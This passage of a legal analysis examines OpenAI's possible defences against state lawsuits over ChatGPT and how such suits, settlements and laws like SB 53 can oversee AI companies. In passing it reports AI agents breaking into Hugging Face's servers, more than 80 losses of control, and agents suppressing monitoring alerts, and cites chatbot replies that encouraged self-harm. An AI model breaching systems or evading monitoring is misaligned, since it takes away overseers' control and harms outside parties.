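Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law behind the Fifth Circuit's July ruling on the SCOPE Act, protects a service from liability only for information that "another information content provider" supplied. The Act defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI itself seems to fit that definition when ChatGPT writes an answer.

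OpenAI still included Section 230 among its defences when it answered the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents in November 2025. Its best argument is that a model reworks other people's writing in response to a user's request. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google after a search result ran together text about two court cases and made an innocent man look like a child abuser. But the words in that search result came from someone else's web page, whereas no third party wrote the message telling Zane Shamblin "I'm not here to stop you."

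There are other signs that Section 230 may not protect OpenAI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not cover AI that generates its own poetry or polemics. A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case about a ten-year-old who died attempting a "blackout challenge". It held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression and fell outside Section 230, even though users had made the videos. By that reasoning, text generated by a company's chatbot can surely count as the company's own expression too. No appeals court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers chatbot output.

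Section 230 is a weaker defence still against claims about OpenAI's advertising. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024), the family of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued the company behind an anonymous messaging app, which had promised to unmask and ban bullies. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the family's product liability claims but not their claim that the company had lied about its own policy. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe is likewise a company's statement about its own product.

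Section 230 could complicate Texas's claim under the SCOPE Act, which may not cover ChatGPT at all. Texas could argue that group chats bring ChatGPT under the Act, but they are the one part of the service where users read what other users write, and Section 230 does protect OpenAI there. It probably wouldn't excuse OpenAI from the Act's duties to register users' ages and give parents tools, though, because OpenAI can carry those out without reading or removing anyone's messages.

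### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

OpenAI has a better defence under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish or restrict speech. This defence is hard to combine with Section 230, for which OpenAI must show that ChatGPT's words come from other people. Its free-speech argument is stronger the more it can show that it shaped those words itself. A defendant can still plead both and let the judge choose.

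The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive what the chatbot wrote. Judge Anne Conway let the company raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

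Conway left the First Amendment question open so that she could return to it with more evidence, so My Privacy Blog goes too far in describing her ruling as a rejection of that defence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before she could revisit the question, and no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

OpenAI can say that people use ChatGPT to learn about politics, religion and medicine, and that a reader's right to information doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The Supreme Court protected video games as speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). But people write the scripts for video games, whereas nobody at OpenAI has chosen or even read most of ChatGPT's answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett similarly asked in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a platform is expressing anything when it lets AI decide which posts are hateful. OpenAI could reply that it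 publishes rules for how its models should behave and trains them to follow those rules. That makes the answers look more like its own speech, but also makes OpenAI look more responsible for them.

None of this gives OpenAI much protection against a deception claim. The Supreme Court held in *Central Hudson* (1980) that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a LinkedIn post promoting ChatGPT is clearly commercial. But a court could easily treat Altman's interviews about the future of humanity as public debate, which is another reason for Texas not to build its case on a remark from 2015.

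California's courts have defined commercial speech broadly. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue Nike under the state's consumer laws over letters and press releases defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. Bonta could use that decision if OpenAI made false statements about how securely it tests its models to reassure customers.

Against the claims about reliability, OpenAI's warnings to users may be a stronger defence than the Constitution. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in Georgia two days before the *Garcia* ruling, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT can be wrong. But *Walters* was a defamation case about one reader, who soon realised that the accusation was false, whereas Texas's and Florida's claims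 concern what OpenAI told the public.

The First Amendment is a bigger threat to Florida's claims about what ChatGPT told people. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has raised it against the widow of a man killed at Florida State University, and that she replied it can't shield the company's conduct. The dispute overlaps with the question of whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI denies. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly out of concern for free speech. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. ChatGPT is more like a chart when someone asks it whether two drugs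 are safe together, and more like a book when someone discusses the meaning of life with it.

### Free speech and the orders the states want

The First Amendment may be an obstacle to an injunction even if a state wins its case. If a model's output is speech, barring OpenAI from releasing a model until an evaluator approves it looks like a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other control on speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system because the censor didn't have to justify a ban in court and the cinema had no guarantee of a prompt ruling. Texas's evaluator clause, as reported, sets no deadline for approval.

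Florida's objection to first-person language would also be hard to defend, because a judge would be telling OpenAI which pronouns its chatbot may use. Florida could argue that the word "I" misleads lonely users into thinking they are talking to somebody, but a regular reminder that ChatGPT is software would address that problem and restrict OpenAI far less.

Barring minors from ChatGPT altogether could violate their free-speech rights. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. States have more power to restrict minors' access to sexual material, as the Court confirmed in its 2025 decision on Texas's age checks for pornographic websites, but most of what teenagers ask ChatGPT about isn't sexual.

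An order to stop making false safety claims raises none of these difficulties, and neither does much of the parental-consent order that Florida wants. Courts also usually allow the government to require plain factual warnings in commercial settings, under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The states could probably get OpenAI to disclose its safeguards' failure rate to parents without a serious constitutional dispute.

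### Who caused the harm?

On causation, OpenAI argues that someone else's decision came between ChatGPT and the harm. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three private suits over the Florida State University shooting, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In another filing, OpenAI said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

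OpenAI can draw some support from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies did not aid and abet a terrorist attack merely by letting a terrorist group use a service open to everyone. That case was about a federal terrorism law, but judges may find its reasoning persuasive when they consider Florida's and Texas's claims that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters.

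However, a crime doesn't always break the chain of causation. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop assistant in Florida sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend and left her paralysed. The Florida Supreme Court let her sue the shop, because a seller who can see that a buyer is dangerous shouldn't sell him a gun.

Florida will say that ChatGPT was in a similar position, since the gunman had asked it about mass shootings before he asked how to operate his handgun. OpenAI can reply that no employee saw those messages and that explaining how to use a gun is very different from selling one. Much may depend on whether OpenAI's automated systems flagged the conversations, because if they did, the company will struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

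Suicide raises a different problem because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, though they make exceptions. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), the Florida Supreme Court let a widower sue his wife's doctor over her suicide even though she was living at home rather than in a hospital. OpenAI is not a doctor, so Florida would first have to persuade a judge that the company owed its users a comparable duty.

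OpenAI has also blamed Adam Raine's death on misuse of ChatGPT, including his breach of terms that forbid under-18s from using it without a parent's permission. This is one of its less appealing arguments, because product law generally expects companies to plan for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that a 16-year-old won't read the terms.

Recent verdicts over social media suggest that juries will at least consider claims that a digital product harmed people. A California jury awarded $6 million in such a case in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Tom's Hardware reports that in August New Mexico won a $567 million order to abate a public nuisance, on top of its earlier verdict against Meta. These results give Florida some encouragement but don't prove anything about ChatGPT.

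Causation matters much less in the Texas and Arizona cases, because the states' deception claims don't require an injury. It would become an issue if the states sought to recover money for people who had lost it. A judge who doubts that ChatGPT hurt anybody may also set a low penalty.

OpenAI has no user or criminal to blame for the break-in at Hugging Face, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 stops it from blaming its agents. Under the law, a company that developed or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

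### Has the federal government overridden state law?

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considers too burdensome. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. He also asked for a proposal for a national AI law that would leave state child safety rules in place.

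The order does not by itself give OpenAI a defence, because a president can't override state law on his own. Preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The order also concerns laws about AI, whereas the four states rely mainly on consumer protection statutes and older law that also apply to businesses outside AI, such as car dealers.

A more relevant part of the order directed the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when a state law that makes AI models alter their "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deception. Most of the states' complaints are about false or manipulative answers. But if ChatGPT correctly explained how to operate a handgun, that answer was truthful, and OpenAI could cite the Commission's view against Florida. A judge would not have to follow that view, because a policy statement doesn't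 have the force of law.

Congress could override state AI laws, but no federal law doing so is known to have passed by early December. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Even the moratorium's last compromise version, which never came to a vote, would have exempted general laws on unfair and deceptive practices, as long as they didn't burden AI too heavily.

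In March 2026, the White House sent Congress new recommendations that would again let states enforce general laws protecting consumers and children. But they would stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when a third party uses a model unlawfully. If Congress adopted both limits, OpenAI could use the limit on regulating development against California's nuisance claim and the limit on penalties for third-party use against Florida's claims about shootings. However, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that there would be "no liability shield" for AI's safety risks, as quoted by Chat GPT Is Eating the World.

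OpenAI failed to get into federal court by relying on COPPA, but the law could still give it a defence to Florida's fourth count. COPPA forbids states from imposing liability that is inconsistent with its rules, so OpenAI could argue that only federal law can punish a breach of COPPA. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Jones v. Google* (2023), holding that a state may punish the same conduct that COPPA prohibits. Florida's courts don't have to follow the decision, but its reasoning is sensible, because a state that copies a federal rule isn't contradicting it.

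### Which defences threaten which suit?

| Suit | Most serious of these defences | Next most serious | Least serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Causation, against the negligence and product counts | First Amendment, against claims about ChatGPT's answers and the order on new models | Preemption under current law |
| Texas | First Amendment, against the evaluator clause and the ban on minors | Section 230, if the state relies on group chats | Causation |
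| Arizona | First Amendment, against orders to change ChatGPT's answers | Section 230, against claims about those answers | Causation |
| California | Preemption, if Congress reserves AI development to itself | Causation, over incidents that did little harm | Section 230 |

Florida has the most to lose because it has made the most claims. A judge could dismiss all its negligence and product counts on causation grounds but keep the deception count, which carries civil penalties. The dispute over where Florida can sue has probably ended.

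These defences threaten the remedies Texas seeks more than its allegations. OpenAI's best hope of ending the whole case early is to show that a Texas court has no jurisdiction over it. If that fails, Paxton could plausibly win on deception and get penalties and an order about advertising, but not the evaluator Texas wants.

Of the three ChatGPT suits, Arizona's is the hardest to defeat with these defences. Disputing causation would barely weaken it, and the state isn't known to have asked for a veto over new models. The case is safest where it relies on what OpenAI told parents. The more it relies on the state's power to challenge unfair design, the more OpenAI can argue that Arizona is really objecting to what ChatGPT writes.

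California's lawsuit avoids most of the speech questions, because breaking into a company's servers is conduct rather than speech, even when an agent does it by writing code. Section 230 doesn't help OpenAI, because California isn't suing it for publishing someone else's words. Unless Congress steps in, OpenAI will have to defend itself mainly on the facts and on the limits of nuisance law.

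## How much oversight of frontier AI companies can such suits give the states?

No state routinely inspects frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, the way a health department inspects restaurants. But a state can do part of an inspector's job through a lawsuit, which can force a company to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The suit can also end with rules for how the company behaves, even if no court decides that it broke the law.

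### How a lawsuit can work as regulation

An attorney general can often demand documents before suing. According to theinnovationattorney, the demands that 42 states served on OpenAI in June cover two years of internal product decisions. Such demands can uncover incidents that a company has not made public. Rob Bonta says OpenAI told his office about dozens of such incidents, involving its agents, during California's investigation.

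Once a case begins, lawyers can question a company's employees under oath, and a trial makes their answers public. When several states took Meta to trial in August 2026, jurors spent the first week hearing from the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, and from employees who had designed its apps or studied how teenagers used them, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). Lawyers expected to call Mark Zuckerberg too, but a settlement ended the trial in its second week. Settling gets a state its remedies sooner, but the public misses testimony it would have heard at trial.

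An injunction lets a judge supervise a company for years, but the state has to win first. In a settlement, a company may accept terms that a judge would not have imposed. If the judge signs the agreement as a consent judgment, the company must obey it like any other court order.

A suit can put pressure on a company before any of this happens. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and theinnovationattorney points out that federal rules require a company in that position to describe material lawsuits and government investigations. An order to restructure ChatGPT would change the product investors are trying to value. That gives OpenAI a reason to settle, though investors may care more about ending the uncertainty than about how safe ChatGPT becomes.

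One state's order can also affect people elsewhere. OpenAI would probably not want to train and maintain a separate model for Texas, so an order about the model itself might change ChatGPT for everyone. But OpenAI could switch on age checks and parental alerts state by state.

### The Meta settlement

The states suing OpenAI can copy a recent success against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without proper consent. The trial opened on 18 August 2026 in a federal court in Oakland, California. It covered consumer protection claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and claims by 29 states under COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, according to The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen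 safety settlement* (2026).

Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories. Texas announced its own agreement for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the multistate agreement as a consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026).

Some reports put the settlement at $17 billion and others at $18 billion, mainly because some of them include Texas:

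| Who gives the figure | Maximum over ten years | Part that Meta must pay regardless | Includes Texas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) | $17 billion | Not given | No |
| Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) | $17.1 billion | Not given | No |
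| Insurance Journal | $17.1 billion | $12.19 billion | No |
| Meta (2026) | About $18 billion | About $12.7 billion | Yes |

All the totals are maximums. Meta says it owes the last $5.3 billion or so only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and each pay a matching sum. Meta keeps that money if its rivals refuse, so the states, not Meta, have a financial reason to pursue them.

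Meta can afford even the full amount. The guaranteed $12.19 billion comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, called the settlement "peanuts" and did not join it, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*.

New Mexico also stayed out, having already taken Meta to trial on its own. Its penalties and abatement money total about $942 million, according to Fortune (2026). That is roughly $440 per resident, compared with $40 to $55 for California's share of $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. A state that goes to trial alone can get much more per resident than one that settles with a group, but it also risks losing.

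The terms on Meta's conduct matter more than the money as a model for OpenAI. The company agreed to:

- limit under-18s to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and block them between midnight and 6am, unless a parent lifts the restriction;
- silence most notifications during school hours and at night;
- hide the number of likes, ban cosmetic-surgery filters and offer a feed that isn't personalised;
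- answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours;
- get better at detecting teenagers who pose as adults, and remove children under 13;
- stop making false or misleading statements about its safety features.

An independent auditor will test whether Meta complies and report to the states each year for five years. The auditor can also take concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta has six months to make the product changes. The time limit and the night block don't apply to direct messages, and Meta has committed to both restrictions for only five years unless its competitors sign up.

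Meta says the new protections will apply in the participating states and territories. The agreement therefore doesn't entitle teenagers in Florida or New Mexico to them, although Meta could choose to extend them. The agreement covers nearly the whole country because so many states joined, not because Meta applied one state's victory everywhere.

Much of this would transfer easily to ChatGPT. A settlement could require age detection, working alerts to parents and an end to misleading safety claims. An auditor could check the alerts by setting up test accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did in October. These terms would provide real oversight of ChatGPT as a consumer product, but the Meta agreement includes nothing like supervision of how a company trains its models or contains experimental agents. California would have to negotiate terms of that kind from scratch.

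The states also have less bargaining power than they had with Meta. Eleven have sued OpenAI, compared with 42 that sued Meta in 2023. The 42-state investigation of OpenAI could still lead to more suits.

### California's law on frontier AI

Three states have passed laws aimed more directly at AI. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold only very large models reach.

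Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek the Act's penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation.

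Bonta isn't known to have made a claim under SB 53, although the Act seems to fit his case. He accuses OpenAI of failing to set up monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework calls for, and a company that doesn't follow its published framework breaks SB 53. The penalties he wants are those of California's consumer protection statutes. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $400,000 under those statutes and $80 million under SB 53, so he would seem to be giving up a lot of money.

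One likely reason is the Act's narrow definitions. A catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. The definition also covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI might qualify, but Bonta would have to prove the increase in risk.

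The other likely reason is that SB 53's enforcement section provides for penalties but doesn't mention injunctions. Bonta wants to change how OpenAI tests its models, and he can ask for that under public nuisance and consumer protection law. He could still cite a breach of SB 53 as the *unlawful* act in his claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

The Act is even less useful to Texas, Florida and Arizona. They can't enforce a California statute, and a chatbot could contribute to deaths one at a time for years without any single incident reaching the threshold of 50.

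### New York and Texas

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows SB 53 closely. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that they occurred. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the companies. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers dropped that rule after the governor negotiated changes.

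None of the four suits uses the RAISE Act, because only New York can enforce it and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 17 November New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act and supply technical expertise to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring. James also leads the 42-state investigation of OpenAI, so New York may soon have both the evidence and a law under which to use it.

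The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime. It also bans other uses, such as systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material. The attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and up to $200,000 for one it couldn't. A continuing violation can bring penalties of up to $40,000 a day.

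Texas's ordinary consumer protection law, the DTPA, is more useful against an AI company than this Act, even though the Act's top penalty is twenty times as large. Neither of Ken Paxton's two claims against OpenAI relies on the Act. To use it, he would have to prove that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to encourage people to kill themselves or others, and the evidence so far suggests that the company was careless or in a hurry instead. He would also have had to give OpenAI 60 days to correct a violation before suing, and the Texas deaths his office has publicised happened in 2025, before the Act was in force.

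| Law | In force | What it mainly controls | Highest penalty | Known claim in the four suits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Catastrophic risk and what companies disclose about it | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Much the same | $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| Responsible AI Governance Act (Texas) | January 2026 | Certain intentional misuses | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day | No |

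### The agreements over OpenAI's restructuring

California, which supervises OpenAI's charitable assets, and Delaware, where the company is incorporated, already have a different kind of leverage over it. Investors wanted OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation to go ahead, and either state's attorney general could have gone to court to stop it.

Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, used that leverage to raise concerns about children in a letter to OpenAI's board on 5 September 2025, ten days after Adam Raine's parents sued. After meeting Sam Altman that month, Bonta said he felt Altman was "authentically committed" to addressing the problems, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*.

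Both attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the reorganisation. In return, OpenAI accepted that directors of its main for-profit company must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The head of the Foundation's safety committee can't sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI also promised to give notice of major changes to its governance and, in the agreement with California, to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

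These terms control more of how the company is run than most injunctions would, and the states obtained them without having to prove wrongdoing. The Hugging Face break-in still happened nine months later. The committee can halt a model's release, but that may be too late if the danger arises during testing, as it did there.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 civic, labour and philanthropic groups, had already asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that the groups wanted an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a check on whether its board was independent. Bonta isn't known to have accused OpenAI of breaching the agreement, but his lawsuit suggests he no longer considers the agreement's safety commitments sufficient.

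### The federal inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It had opened the investigation over the summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). By 15 October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (Washenko, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, 2026).

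Unlike a state suit, this inquiry covers several companies and can lead to an FTC order that applies across the country. But the FTC generally has to obtain an order and can seek penalties only if the company then breaks it, whereas a state can seek penalties for a first deceptive practice.

The current administration's attitude is also hard to predict. The FTC confirmed its investigation of AI labs a day after technology leaders signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The FTC has also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws.

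In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, but such an investigation can end without any public action. The states that sued in 2026 evidently did not want to wait for the results. An FTC settlement with OpenAI wouldn't normally prevent a state from enforcing its own law, though a judge might see less need for a second set of rules.

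### What lawsuits do well

A lawsuit can begin quickly. Bonta sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. California's legislature took nearly two years to go from its first frontier AI bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, to a law in force. An attorney general also doesn't need to predict a new technology's dangers, because a ban on deceiving people covers even products that lawmakers didn't foresee.

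Suits can produce evidence that disclosure laws do not capture. SB 53 requires companies to report only the most serious incidents, and the state keeps those reports confidential. Bonta's investigation produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control, many of which probably fell below the law's reporting threshold.

Congress has failed to agree on a national AI law, but attorneys general of both parties have supported this approach, with 47 states signing the same agreement with Meta. It would therefore be risky for OpenAI to count on the next election to end the states' interest.

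### Where they fall short

A suit that starts quickly can still take years. Meta's changes are due in early 2027, more than three years after the states sued. If the October suits against OpenAI moved at the same pace, they would settle in August 2029. In February 2026, before any state had sued, OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o, the model that Florida blames for many of the worst examples it cites. A court order based on one model's behavior may have little relevance to the models in use when it takes effect.

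Lawsuits also mostly follow harm. Florida's, for example, uses Adam Raine's death as evidence. California's nuisance claim is partly an attempt to act earlier, but it relies heavily on incidents that have already happened.

OpenAI objects most strongly to being singled out. In a statement that Levy quotes, its spokesperson said it wants rules for the whole industry and "not just one company". This is a reasonable policy argument, because users can switch to a rival chatbot and a careful company would gain little from being the only one under an order.

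It is a weaker answer to the lawsuits themselves, because rules for the industry would not make OpenAI's own past statements true. SB 53 also already covers every large developer, and not all of OpenAI's leaders have welcomed such laws. The company's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

The Meta agreement offers a partial solution. Some of its terms become stricter if competitors accept them, so the states could settle with OpenAI on moderate terms that tighten once Google and others sign. The states would still have to persuade or sue each competitor.

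Separate courts could also give OpenAI conflicting orders. Suppose one judge told the company to delete teenagers' conversations when a parent asks, and another told it to keep those conversations so that an auditor could check how ChatGPT handles talk of suicide. OpenAI might comply with both by treating the two states' users differently. It couldn't do that if the orders concerned how it trains a model that everyone uses. The strictest order might then apply in effect nationwide, though people in the other 49 states had no say in choosing the judge who issued it.

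Those judges rarely have technical staff. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* quotes Reuters as reporting that the October suits ask courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are "aligned with human values". Researchers have no agreed test for such alignment, and a county judge in Iowa or Arizona can't be expected to invent one. The outside evaluator Texas proposes would give a court expertise but not a standard for judging alignment.

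For these reasons, the suits seem most useful for overseeing what OpenAI tells the public and how it treats children. A court can judge whether a parental alert works without understanding how language models work. In these suits, the states have much less to offer on how to train a frontier model safely. SB 53's continuing duties are a better tool for that, even if the Act is mostly about disclosure.

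### Are the suits political?

Paxton is the easiest of the attorneys general to accuse of playing politics. He sued OpenAI eleven days before his US Senate election, and Elon Musk was backing his campaign financially. Musk's company makes Grok, a rival chatbot that has faced criticism for letting users turn photographs, including pictures of children, into fake pornography. Klibanoff reports that Texas has taken no action against Musk over this, while California has opened an investigation.

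That contrast is hard to defend for an attorney general who says he wants to protect children from AI. It also makes the orders he seeks look worse, because if Texas made OpenAI wait for an evaluator's approval and left Grok alone, Musk's company could release new models to Texans while OpenAI's were still under review.

Still, in the year before he sued OpenAI, Paxton also sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox. Much of his OpenAI complaint repeats one that Florida filed months earlier, and Arizona's Democratic attorney general makes similar allegations. Even if Musk's money influenced Paxton's choice of target, it doesn't affect whether ChatGPT's parental alerts work. Courts rarely dismiss an otherwise valid case because an official had political reasons for bringing it.

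Only two of the eleven attorneys general who have sued, Bonta and Arizona's Kris Mayes, are Democrats. This imbalance may reflect the parties' views less than it seems to. New York's Democratic attorney general leads an investigation that 42 states have joined, and many of them may be waiting for its results. The Republican attorneys general are also at odds with a Republican president who wants to limit state regulation of AI.

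Bonta had political reasons to look tough on OpenAI, because civic groups had been accusing him for months of being too lenient with the company. It is hard to accuse him of timing his suit for the election, though, since he filed it thirteen days afterwards.

### Who will carry on each case?

Texas's next attorney general will be Nathan Johnson, who beat the Republican Mayes Middleton and will be the first Democrat to lead the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*). Paxton lost his race to the Democrat James Talarico (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton’s Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico*), so he won't be in the Senate to promote the case either.

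The suit won't end when Paxton leaves in January, because the plaintiff is the State of Texas. Johnson can continue, narrow, settle or drop it, and decide whether to keep the private lawyers Paxton hired. He isn't known to have announced his plans. He could keep the deception claim, which is the stronger of the two, and abandon the evaluator clause. He could also investigate Grok, which would be the best answer to the charge of favouritism.

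Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, won re-election (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*). She can therefore continue the case she brought. Florida and California also held elections for attorney general in November, and neither state is known to have changed course on OpenAI since.

The Meta litigation suggests that such cases can continue after the attorneys general who filed them leave office. Kentucky and New Jersey each changed attorneys general between suing Meta in 2023 and settling in 2026, and both remained among the four states leading the case. In both states, though, the new attorney general belonged to the same party as the old one.
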